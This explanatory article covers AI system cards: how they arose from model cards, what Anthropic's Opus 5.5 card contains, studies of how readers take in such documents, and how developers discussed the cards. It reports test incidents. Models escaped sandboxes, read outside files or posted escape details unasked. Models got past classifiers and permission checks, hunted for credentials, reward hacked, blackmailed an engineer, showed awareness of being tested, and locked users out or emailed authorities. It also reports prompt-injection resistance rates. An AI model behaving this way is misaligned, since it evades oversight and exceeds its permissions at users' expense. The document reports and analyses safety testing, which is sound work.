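# How developers, journalists and policymakers read AI system cards

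## What is a system card, and what does it contain?

A system card is a report that an AI company publishes about a new model, usually on the day of its release. It covers what the model can do, which dangers the company looked for, how the model did in safety tests and what safeguards the company added. Some companies call the same document a model card or a model report. System cards follow no standard template, and some recent ones run past 200 pages.

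### From the model card to the system card

System cards grew out of model cards, which are much shorter. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that developers attach a page or two of standard information to each trained machine-learning model they release. The card would state who built the model, what it was for, what data went into it and how it scored. The paper put the most emphasis on breaking down the scores, because a face-analysis model with a good average can still fail badly on older women. It called for results by age, sex or skin type as well as overall, and included a sample card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. The cards were mainly meant for people deciding whether a model suited a particular job.

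Unlike a smile detector, a large language model isn't obviously limited to one task. In March 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used the card format for something closer to a safety report, the *GPT-4 System Card*. In a footnote, OpenAI credits earlier "model cards and system cards" as its inspiration and explains that it often looks at the whole system, meaning the model plus the usage policies, access controls and monitoring around it. OpenAI had recruited more than 50 outside experts to probe GPT-4 for weaknesses. The card covers 12 risk areas, from made-up facts to weapons proliferation, and compares an early version of the model with the one OpenAI launched. It also describes a preliminary test by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, which found that GPT-4 was "probably not yet" able to copy itself and gather resources on its own.

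At the same time, there was less information about how the model was made. Mitchell and her colleagues had wanted a description of the training data. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published with the card, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and how the dataset was built, citing competition and safety. OpenAI also acknowledged that the card was "not comprehensive", that it had picked the examples to illustrate particular dangers, and that its outside experts came mostly from English-speaking, Western countries.

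Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, still publishes short summaries alongside its long system cards. Its Transparency Hub has a table for each model with a description, a release date and acceptable uses, and a link to the full system card.

### The parts of the Claude Opus 5.5 card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, is a fair specimen of the current form. Anthropic compares the model throughout with its predecessor, Opus 5, and with Mythos 5.1, a model from the start of September that only vetted users can reach directly. (Fable 5.1, which also comes up often, is Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards, for general use.)

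The card opens with an executive summary, which consists mostly of conclusions. One is that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its makers did not intend, is "low". Any reader can compare these conclusions with the chapters they are based on. Finding out whether they are true takes more than that comparison, and how much more depends on the chapter.

**Safety-framework evaluations.** A safety framework is a company's published policy stating which dangerous abilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. It includes, for example, a threshold named CB-1 for a model that could give people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. A higher threshold, CB-2, covers a model that could replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a novel chemical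 or biological weapon. Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Opus 5 defines both. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 abilities but not CB-2, and released it with the biological safeguards it already used for Fable 5.1.

The evidence for such decisions comes largely from capability evaluations, tests of what a model can do at its best. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran several of these tests on Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). In one, the model worked on a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

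A low score in such a test can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the tester did a poor job of drawing it out. Testers use the term "elicitation" for the prompts, tools and effort that go into getting a model's best performance. For example, before METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version of the model, evidently one without the usual guardrails, and a guide to setting up its coding software (METR, 2026). Without that version and the guide, a tester might have given the same model a lower score and thought it safer.

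The claim that a model falls short of a threshold is a judgment based on many scores. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November card, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) called these judgments "a function of vibes", though he thought most of the decisions were right. To check such a judgment on biology, an outsider would need both specialist knowledge and a version of the model without its biological safeguards.

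Outside testing went further on AI research capabilities. Anthropic wrote that Opus 5.5 is far from substituting for its own scientists and engineers, and that its internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. It added that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". METR tested the model's capabilities on five tasks over ten business days, under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR stated that it had not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold and had not tried to judge the model's alignment. The outside check was real, but narrower than a quick reading of Anthropic's sentence would suggest.

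The claims about cyber tests are mainly comparisons. Opus 5.5 equals or beats Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber evaluation that Anthropic reports. A well-placed outsider can test such claims. The UK government's AI Security Institute, for example, ran its own cyber exercises on Opus 5 in the summer. An ordinary customer would struggle to do this, because Anthropic's classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and block suspected attacks, would affect the results.

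In this chapter's summary, Anthropic also reports that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a jailbreak is a trick that gets a model past its safeguards). Nobody can confirm this claim, though one outsider with a working critical-severity jailbreak could refute it.

**Safeguards and harmlessness.** This chapter covers how the model responds to harmful requests and whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. The claims are rates, usually compared with the previous model's. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on single harmful requests, mainly ones about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. Outsiders can test this part more easily than any other safety chapter, since anyone with an account can type in a request, but reproducing the exact rates would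 require Anthropic's prompts and grading rules.

**Agentic safety.** An agent is a model that takes actions, such as editing files or operating a computer, as well as answering questions. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production, so the results don't describe the safeguarded version that customers use. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with benign and dual-use security tasks and refused malicious requests least often. For a simulated covert influence campaign, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training, which outsiders cannot test unless the company provides it.

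The chapter also covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. Outsiders can repeat some of this work because Anthropic partly relies on tests that other people built. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, includes results on an external benchmark.

The **alignment assessment** chapter covers what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. Anthropic's main instrument is an automated behavioral audit, which puts the model through thousands of simulated scenarios to see, for example, whether it misleads users or cooperates with misuse. In its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic reported the best scores of any model to date. It had also widened its alignment tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled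 on real incidents.

Besides the audit, Anthropic reviewed training data, examined the model's internal workings and monitored its use inside the company for the Fable 5.1 card. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, Mythos 5.1 found a way past a safety classifier or a faulty permission check. Outsiders cannot recompute that figure without Anthropic's logs, but they sometimes contribute evidence of their own. For example, a testing partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off test environment, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and included it in the card.

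Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes all of these results harder to interpret. A model that spots a staged fraud might refuse to take part, then behave differently when the fraud is real. Anthropic looks for signs of this awareness inside the model. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's reviewing system linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 36% of the audit transcripts for Opus 5.5. The share rose to 43% for Mythos 5.2 in November. cheema objects that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, the awareness changes behaviour. Without one, it is hard to know how much of a good audit score would carry over to ordinary use.

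Anthropic's cards from July and early September end with two more chapters. One covers model welfare, meaning how the model appears to regard its own circumstances. The other gives benchmark scores for coding, science and office work. Outsiders can check more in this chapter than in any other because many of the benchmarks come from third parties.

### System cards and risk reports

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which are easy to confuse with system cards. According to the Opus 5 card, a system card accompanies each model release and covers that model. A risk report comes out periodically, covers all the company's models at the time and makes a case for how much danger those models pose overall.

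Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, presents the company's case on misalignment in eight numbered claims, the first of which is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report lists several limitations, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. A system card mostly records what a new model changes in that case. In July, Anthropic rated the alignment risk from Opus 5 as very low. The Fable 5.1 card raised the rating to "low rather than very low", cited recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, and referred readers to the August report, which contains the full argument.

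### Who runs the tests, and who reads the results

The company that develops a model chooses the tests, runs most of them, writes the system card and publishes it with the product, which shapes how people read the card. Anthropic states in its Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 cards that it ran most of the evaluations in-house. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) similarly states that, except where noted, the results come from evaluations that OpenAI ran itself in an offline setting. Outside testers work on terms the company agrees to. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

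This is partly for practical reasons, since before release only the company has the model, and only the company can decide who else sees its internals or a version without safeguards. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential. But they think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", and they want independent auditors to have access to non-public information. They say public documents rarely give enough detail to show the precise conditions of a test, whether its result generalises, or whether the company softened or withheld bad news. The cards do disclose some failures, such as the results on illegal substances and the sandbox incident, but readers can't tell from these how many others the company left out.

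Readers also want different things from the cards. Software developers want to know whether the model will do their work at the price, and where it will get in the way. A developer of security tools, for example, might care most about a line saying that Anthropic has temporarily widened its safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce false alarms. Journalists need something new that they can explain the same day. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026), a VentureBeat story from release day, led with performance and price. Officials are less interested in either. They want to know whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, what the company did about it, and whether the company has met its legal duties, now that California and the European Union have rules on the subject.

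## Who reads the cards, and how much do they take in?

Nobody has to read a system card before using the model, and it is hard to say how many people do. Researchers have studied how people write and read AI documentation, but mostly with documents far shorter than a system card. Three of the four studies below mainly cover model cards for small open models, which anyone can download and run. The fourth used documents about imaginary supermarket systems. None of the researchers counted how many people read the card for a frontier model (one of the most capable systems).

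### What readers make of a short card

*Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022) reports the most direct test of understanding. The researchers interviewed 20 analysts who used machine-learning models at work but had no university background in machine learning, statistics or computer science. Each analyst spent part of an hour-long session reading a standard model card and thinking aloud about it. The card described a program for sentiment analysis, which labels a sentence as positive or negative. Almost half of the analysts couldn't work this out from the card. Four of them took the program for a general text classifier and didn't know what it would produce. Three of those who got it right were unsure.

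Some of the trouble was specific to this model, because it was adapted from an older one and the analysts had to piece together information from two cards. But the researchers had already shown the card to ten experts in machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, and all ten doubted that a non-expert would understand it or know what to do with it. Six named jargon as a key failing.

The researchers then built an interactive version. It put the model's purpose up front, explained technical terms and let people type in their own sentences to see how the model would label them. Eighteen of the 20 analysts found it easier to read and understand. But they had all seen the standard card first, so they already knew something about the model.

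The redesign did little to engage analysts with the parts about risk. The researchers had included ready-made test sentences on sensitive subjects, but only four analysts thought these could prompt a discussion. One analyst asked how anyone was supposed to know which uses were unintended, and others found safety and ethics too abstract to worry about. This may be the most important finding for system cards, which devote so much space to safety. One analyst also expected to give up after 30 or 40 seconds if the right information was hard to find.

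### What the developers leave out

Information about a model's limits is often missing. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Of the 74,970 models it hosted in October 2022, 32,111 (about 43%) had a model card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

The average card was only 191 words long. Liang and colleagues searched the cards for keywords to see which standard sections developers had filled in. About 74% of the cards had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation. Among the cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a section on limitations and 47% had one on evaluation.

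Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, read a smaller sample of 132 documents by hand. The sample consisted of 102 model cards from companies, Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub, and 30 ordinary project descriptions that were not presented as model cards. The researchers turned the 2019 model card proposal by Mitchell and her colleagues into 22 yes-or-no questions and checked each document against them. For 18 of the 22 questions, fewer than half of the documents had an answer. Only 32% mentioned uses that the model was not suited to, and only 35% discussed ethics or bias. Fewer than 10% supported that discussion with a measurement.

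These figures are generous, because even a vague sentence counted as a "yes". One card described its model as a Dutch language model without specifying whether it would work on news, reviews or transcribed speech. By contrast, the chip company Nvidia warned that its people-detecting model might miss objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels or more than 20% hidden. About a third of the documents linked to an academic paper without summarising its main points.

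Company cards and GitHub model cards generally covered more of the questions than Hugging Face cards. Hugging Face displays every project description under the label "Model Card", but the label alone seems to have made little difference. On average, Hugging Face cards were about as informative as GitHub descriptions that never mentioned model cards.

Bhat and colleagues thought that developers needed reminding while they were still building the model. They made DocML, an add-on for the notebook software in which data scientists write and test code. It shows the model card headings beside the code, so developers can see when the ethics section is missing. In a lab study with 16 participants, data scientists who had the tool adopted better documentation habits and thought more deliberately about ethical concerns. The study was small and tested people who write cards, so it doesn't show whether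 anyone would read the improved versions.

### Does a card change what people do?

Liang and colleagues ran an experiment on Hugging Face to test whether adding a detailed card affects how often a model is downloaded. They picked 42 popular models that had no card, or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The team uploaded them in two batches in November 2022, then compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models without new cards as a control group.

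Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the control group showed no significant change. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, about the same as the control group's 2.4%.

The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But Thanksgiving fell on November 24 that year, within three weeks of both uploads, so it doesn't explain why only one batch showed an effect. With 16 models, a couple that happened to become popular could account for much of the 29%. Even a real increase wouldn't prove that people had read the cards, since a long, tidy page may make a model look well maintained.

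Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) had more control over what people read in *Impact Assessment Card*. They recruited 235 people in the United States: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public matched to the US population by age, sex and race. They invented two supermarket systems: a checkout that recognises customers' faces and a camera that reads number plates in the car park. For each system, they wrote a full impact assessment report and a card that presented much the same content in short phrases, with checkboxes and a coloured bar for the level of risk.

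Each participant received the report for one system and the card for the other. After reading each document, they wrote an email of 50 to 250 words for or against the system. Developers and compliance experts wrote to an ethics committee, and members of the public to whoever had installed the system. Two of the researchers marked the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used. A top mark required a clear recommendation and varied arguments specific to the system.

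| Group | Average mark with report | Average mark with card | Average time with report | Average time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

The developers, compliance experts and members of the public all wrote better emails with the card and finished sooner. The first two groups gained at least as much as the public did, so long reports are a problem for specialists as well as laypeople. Among members of the public, 70% preferred the card, compared with 58% in each of the other two groups.

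The marks measure how well participants used the card, which is not quite the same as good judgment. The card listed risks and their remedies, and the markers gave credit for mentioning both. Nobody could check whether participants made the right decision, because the systems were imaginary and the researchers left the choice to the participants.

Some participants also distrusted the card's brevity. One developer worried that "there may be something missing in the big picture". Bogucka and colleagues cite a similar result from Bracamonte and colleagues, who gave non-experts short and long versions of a model card. They found the short version easier to understand, but it made them trust the AI slightly less. Bogucka and colleagues don't think a card can replace a detailed report when a company has to provide evidence that it complies with the rules.

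How much of this applies to frontier system cards is a matter of judgment. The findings on blank sections and downloads come from small open models, whereas Claude can't be downloaded and few customers need a card to tell them what it is for. The problems of jargon and impatient readers probably apply, since system cards are longer and more technical than anything in these studies.

The results may overstate how much an ordinary reader takes in. Crisan and colleagues paid each analyst $125. Bogucka and colleagues paid about $12 an hour and included questions to catch people who weren't paying attention. Someone who opens a system card on release day has no such reason to keep reading. The "full" report in the supermarket experiment was also fairly short compared with a system card. Participants took under ten minutes on average to read it and write their email.

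### How long a system card takes to read

In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, published in the newsletter Free Systems in September 2026, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) counted about 476,000 words across 22 model and system cards. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, roughly 160 times the length of the average card on Hugging Face. Anthropic's were the longest on average.

At 250 words a minute, an assumed speed for ordinary prose, an average system card would take just over two hours to read and the whole set nearly 32 hours, or four working days. Tables, test names and statistics slow most people down. At 150 words a minute, an average card would take almost three and a half hours and the set 53 hours.

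The cards also arrive in bunches. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models in the week before Campsie and colleagues wrote their post. Four system cards of average length would fill a working day even at the faster speed.

A reader who did all this would still struggle to compare the models. As Campsie and colleagues explain, some companies report dozens of numerical tests and others only a handful, and companies often test different things. When two companies report the same benchmark (a standard test), they may have used different versions of it, or given the model different tools or more time to answer. On several well-known benchmarks, the leading models now score so close to the maximum that the remaining differences mean little. Some companies have only just begun to publish detailed cards. Campsie and colleagues note that Grok 4.6, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the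 first Grok model with an extensive card.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) measures part of the problem, using about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The results come from leaderboards, testing software and developers' reports. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a result. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same measure, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. Some of these differences may be due to chance, which the threshold doesn't account for.

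The reader usually can't tell what caused a difference, because for 96.5% of the scores the source left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answer. Reuel and colleagues compared 180 pairings for which both a developer and an outside tester had published results. The developers had given none of the basic settings, and the outside testers had given about a sixth of them.

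### Reading on other people's behalf

Because these documents are so long, most people who hear about a finding probably hear it from someone else who has read the card. This happens inside companies too. In the interviews by Crisan and colleagues, 18 of the 20 analysts mentioned, unprompted, how the interactive card would help them explain a model to colleagues or clients. For frontier models, reporters, specialist bloggers and others relay the cards to the public, and they differ greatly in how much they include.

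Mowshowitz keeps more of a card's content than most writers do. His November review of the card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 has 37 headings, most of which give the number of the matching section in the card so readers can look up the original. He quotes long passages and adds his own verdict.

This treatment has a good chance of preserving caveats. In the part on biology, for example, Mowshowitz quotes a result from an exercise on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But he also quotes Anthropic's statement that no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Someone who saw only the first result would get a much more alarming picture.

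Mowshowitz has reviewed so many cards that he now focuses on what is new. He covers the chapter on training in one sentence because he found no meaningful difference from earlier versions. This suits his regular readers, but a newcomer would miss a good deal of background. The reviews may not save much time either, since Campsie and colleagues describe them as often "book-length". They are also opinionated, so a reader gets the card's contents together with Mowshowitz's disputes with Anthropic, such as whether the model has crossed a threshold for autonomy.

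Campsie and colleagues wanted to know whether the most useful parts of hundreds of pages of documentation would fit on something the size of a Pokémon card. They made Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website with 28 trading cards for models from nine companies.

The summary of the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a picture, a rating of "CAP99" and tags for reasoning, mathematics and agentic work. Two sentences name advanced mathematics and learning unfamiliar games as the main results, and add that the tests on business processes "still leave substantial work unfinished". Benchmark scores follow, starting with 99.9 on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning. A small line gives the length of the original as 28,000 words.

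Cards like this let anyone compare two models in a minute and see how much each company published. But they have little room for the conditions behind each number, which Campsie and colleagues themselves consider essential to a fair comparison. Two ratings side by side look like measurements on the same scale, even if the companies ran different tests.

The supermarket experiment offers some support for short formats in general, but not much for one as short as a trading card. Bogucka and colleagues gave their card much the same content as their report and mainly changed the wording and layout. A trading card can't hold 28,000 words, so its makers have to drop nearly everything, and the reader depends on their choices.

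Reuel and colleagues take a third approach and let readers choose the level of detail. Their website, called Evaluation Cards like their paper, presents the same records in two modes. The research mode lists exactly which settings are missing and how the tests differed. The summary mode, which is the default, is meant for officials and other non-technical readers. It replaces the list of missing settings with a plain sentence: "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also briefly notes what each benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use.

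The summary mode came partly from interviews with people in policy roles. All of them said that policymakers need clear takeaways because they have little time to piece together technical results. One interviewee called the time saved "huge". Reuel and colleagues have not yet systematically tested the mode with users, so it is too early to say whether it helps officials understand the results better.

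Evaluation Cards records who reported a score and what they failed to report, which summaries often leave out. But it is built around benchmark scores, and much of a system card is other material. Incidents that produce no score, such as Mythos 5.1 breaking out of its test environment, don't fit the format, and neither do the company's reasons for considering a model safe enough to release.

AI models can write summaries too, and Evaluation Cards already uses some. Its benchmark descriptions come from a tool called Auto-BenchmarkCards. A language model drafts each description from the benchmark's published paper and online records, and the tool checks the draft for factual consistency. So far, 211 of the 635 benchmarks have a description.

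A reader can also give a whole system card to a chatbot and ask for the main points, or for everything about one subject, such as prompt injection. This is faster than the alternatives, and it is the only one that starts from the reader's own question. But the reader can't see what the chatbot left out. It might report a high rate of harmful behaviour, for example, without mentioning that the test ran without the usual safeguards. Unless it also consults earlier cards, it can't point out that a test from the last release is missing, though a regular reviewer might notice. The chatbot may even come from the company that wrote the card. Asking for exact quotations with section numbers makes the answer quicker to check against the original.

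## What do software developers take from a card?

Software developers have more reason than most people to read a system card, since they build products on the model and have to deal with the consequences when it goes wrong. Companies sometimes write cards with developers in mind. In the introduction to the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind says it hopes that more information will "empower developers with deeper insights".

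Forum threads show what some developers notice. One of the busiest is the Hacker News thread on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. Hacker News is a link-sharing site popular with programmers, who vote posts up and debate them in the comments. The thread had 839 points in the stored copy.

Unusually, Anthropic had decided not to sell the model to the public because it was so good at hacking. It instead gave selected companies and open-source maintainers access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix weaknesses in their software first. Most people in the thread were therefore discussing a 244-page document about a model they couldn't use.

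### What the comments were about

The stored copy has 75 readable top-level comments. Another 14 appear only as deleted, flagged or dead. Sorting the 75 by their main point gives these counts:

| Main subject | Comments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Price and access | 16 | The model costs five times as much as Opus |
| Striking anecdotes and passages | 14 | Each Claude model has its own favourite emoji |
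| Benchmark scores | 6 | A coding score jumped to 93% |
| Suspicion of motive | 6 | Anthropic can't meet demand and is calling it caution |
| Alarm | 5 | "why aren't people freaking out?" |
| Close criticism of a test or argument | 2 | The productivity survey compares the model with no AI at all |
| Complaint that nothing can be checked | 2 | "no actual way of verifying any of this" |
| Other | 24 | Jokes, dead links, remarks on the model's name |

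These numbers are rough because many comments make several points, and someone else might sort a few of them differently. For example, three comments counted elsewhere in the table also complain that outsiders can't check the results. The copy also has no replies. An earlier copy of the thread on Anthropic's card recorded 373 comments when the post had only 524 points, so the 75 are at most a fifth of the discussion. The commenters are also not a sample of developers, since they chose to post, some may not write software at all, and people who read the card without a strong reaction probably didn't comment.

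Still, the largest group of comments required hardly any reading. The price came from the Project Glasswing announcement, and the decision to withhold the model is stated in one sentence. Five people quoted that sentence, and each reacted differently. One wrote only "Shame," another suspected that Anthropic couldn't handle the demand, and a third called the decision a "genius move" to inflate the company's value before it sold shares. A fourth expected a competitor to release something similar, and the fifth foresaw a dystopia in which only the powerful have advanced AI.

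Only 21 of the 75 comments quote the card or point to a page, section or footnote, and even these don't prove that the commenter read much of it. Sixteen comments arrived within half an hour of the post. One of them, posted after 16 minutes by a user called refulgentis, listed odd details from across the document, including one from a footnote. Sixteen minutes is too short to read 244 pages, so the user may have started earlier, skimmed, searched for key words or asked a chatbot for help. Three other comments were about the card's length, including a request for an e-book version.

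None of the 75 comments mentions prompt injection (attacks through hidden instructions). The omission makes sense because the commenters had no access to the model, though it would be strange from developers about to build on it.

### A sandwich in the park

One of the most retold passages concerned a test with an earlier version of the model. A simulated user told the model to try to escape from a sealed-off computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model succeeded, then posted details of the escape on some obscure but public websites without being asked. In a footnote, Anthropic added that the researcher learned of the success from an unexpected email while eating a sandwich in a park.

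A user called refulgentis put this first on a list of "Fun bits", and esafak replied, "We are courting trouble." freakynit found the story "simultaneously hilarious and deeply unsettling". \_pdp\_ thought Anthropic had staged the scene for effect and wrote that the "unnecessary dramatisation" cast doubt on the purpose of the release and the validity of the results.

The retellings differ in their facts as well as their tone. refulgentis mentioned that someone had told the model to escape, but left out the unrequested posts. freakynit included the posts but left out the instruction. Someone who saw only the first comment would have read about a model doing as it was told, while someone who saw only the second would have read about a model breaking out on its own initiative. Neither commenter mentioned that this was an earlier version of the model.

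Besides the sandwich anecdote, commenters shared the model's jokes, its fondness for the cultural critic Mark Fisher and the stories it made up when someone typed "hi" over and over. The blogger Molyneux picked out many of the same things in *Highlights from the Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. Molyneux had never read a system card before and read this one because the model itself wasn't available to use. The post has headings for science-fiction fears, "moral bemusement" and the model's quirks, but no benchmark scores.

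### What the closer readers found

The two comments sorted as close criticism are among the most useful in the thread. \_pdp\_ went through about ten passages, including one on a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them around four times as productive as they would be with no AI help. \_pdp\_ pointed out that this is the wrong comparison for anyone who already uses an AI model. A developer can't use it to judge what Mythos Preview adds to Opus 4.6, the best Claude model that ordinary customers could buy.

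Some of \_pdp\_'s other objections are weaker. In one episode, the model lacked the credentials for a task and searched for them in places it wasn't supposed to. \_pdp\_ blamed a badly built sandbox and dismissed the test as invalid. A bad sandbox might explain why the model was able to search those places, but Anthropic was concerned that it tried to.

\_pdp\_ also saw a contradiction in Anthropic calling the model both its best-aligned yet and too dangerous to release. Anthropic had answered this in the same passage by comparing the model to a skilled mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but still put clients in more danger because clients hire skilled guides for harder climbs. Another user had quoted that explanation in full two hours earlier.

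The other close critic, juleiie, focused on Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risks "remain low". Anthropic acknowledged that this involved judgment calls, partly because the model now did so well on most of the concrete tests that the tests could no longer measure much. "Is this not just an admission of defeat?" juleiie asked. That goes too far, since a judgment can be sound without a decisive test score. But Mowshowitz, a much more experienced reader, found the same weakness in a later card.

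Commenters read the card in the same way in the replies, which survive without usernames in a longer copy of the Mythos Preview thread. One subject was SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real bugs from open-source projects. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, up from 80.8% for Opus 4.6. Someone pointed to an OpenAI post advising companies to stop using it. OpenAI had audited a set of problems that models often failed and found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of them. It had also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes, presumably from training data.

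OpenAI recommended a newer version, SWE-bench Pro, instead. The gap was even wider there, at 77.8% to 53.4%, so the flaws in the older benchmark can't account for the whole improvement, although the newer one may have its own flaws.

In another reply, a commenter pointed to a result that affects cost. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, Mythos Preview scored 86.9% to Opus 4.6's 83.7% and used 4.9 times fewer tokens, the chunks of text by which companies charge. At five times Opus 4.6's price per token, Mythos Preview would cost about the same per task. The commenter suspected that Anthropic hadn't given this comparison for its other benchmarks because the results were less flattering.

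Someone else quoted a passage saying that some of Anthropic's staff found the model too slow for interactive work, and that it did better on long tasks it could carry out alone. A developer choosing a coding assistant would probably learn more from this kind of detail than from another benchmark score.

The replies also left out caveats. One person noted that 1 of 18 Anthropic staff surveyed thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and concluded, "So I'd say we've reached this milestone." The other 17 hadn't said so, and Anthropic had added that it expected the number to fall if it discussed the question with the participants.

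Several commenters would not believe any of the claims until outside testers had checked them. Within a week, the UK's AI Security Institute had published its own evaluation supporting the claims about hacking, according to Willison's posts tagged "claude-mythos" (2026).

### An OpenAI card with few takers

The attention the Mythos Preview card received was unusual. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and the Hacker News thread about the launch had 1,700 points and 1,983 comments about 15 hours after it opened. *Hacker News Discussion Summary* (primaprashant, 2025) gives these figures and uses GPT-5 to condense the whole discussion. Its first heading is about coding.

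The thread for the card, 6thbit's post *GPT-5 System Card*, had 57 points and 11 comments when a news feed captured it. The counts for the two threads may come from different times of day, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a gap. The product usually gets more attention than the card, even for an Anthropic model. About an hour after the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the main thread had 558 comments and the thread on its card had 64. With Mythos Preview, people had no product to try, so they were left with the documents.

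GPT-5's card also reached developers through a blog post. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI models, had used GPT-5 for two weeks before its release. His launch-day post, *GPT-5* (Willison, 2025), covered the model's main features, its prices and what could be learned from the card. The Hacker News thread on that post, *GPT-5: Key characteristics, pricing and system card*, reached 643 points, more than ten times as many as the thread for the card. There is no way to tell how many voters cared about the safety results and how many wanted the prices, but because the post covered both, readers who came for one could find the other.

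### What Willison took from the Claude 4 card

Willison had done something similar in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with a joint 120-page card. Like people on Hacker News, he enjoyed the strange parts. In his notes, he compared the card to science fiction, called it "so much fun" and quoted the test in which the model blackmailed an engineer. But he also looked for things that would affect someone building software.

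Willison discussed the card's results on prompt injection, which Anthropic had tested with around 600 scenarios. He noticed that without safeguards, the new flagship, Opus 4, did worse than the older Sonnet 3.7, resisting 71% of attacks compared with 74%. With Anthropic's extra safeguards, Opus 4 resisted 89% and Sonnet 3.7 resisted 88%. Willison wasn't impressed by the 89% either. He wrote that "in application security, 99% is a failing grade," because an attacker can keep trying.

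If about one attack in nine succeeds, a developer can't rely on the model to protect a customer's email account. Willison argued in *Claude 4 System Card* (2025), a Hacker News thread about his post, that filters would never catch everything. He hoped someone would build on CaMeL, a research design that restricts what untrusted text can make an agent do.

Willison also covered reward hacking, in which a model cheats on a task, for example by writing a program that returns the expected answer to a test without solving the problem. Anthropic reported that reward hacking fell by 67% in Opus 4 and 69% in Sonnet 4, compared with Sonnet 3.7. A simple instruction reduced it further. Willison printed the full instruction, which tells the model to write a general solution and to speak up if a test is wrong, so developers could copy it into their own projects.

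One person in the thread thought the 67% drop was nothing special because a better prompt could have achieved it with the old model. But Anthropic had tried such prompts and found that they often failed to improve Sonnet 3.7. Willison's post quoted this finding in the sentence after the 67% figure.

### The model that reported its users

The finding that most troubled developers was that Opus 4 sometimes reported people for wrongdoing. Anthropic had seen this in tests where the user was doing something seriously wrong, the model had access to a command line, and its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer writes for it) contained something like "take initiative". The model might then lock the user out of a system or email journalists and the police. In one example, it tried to send the US Food and Drug Administration a report about a falsified drug trial.

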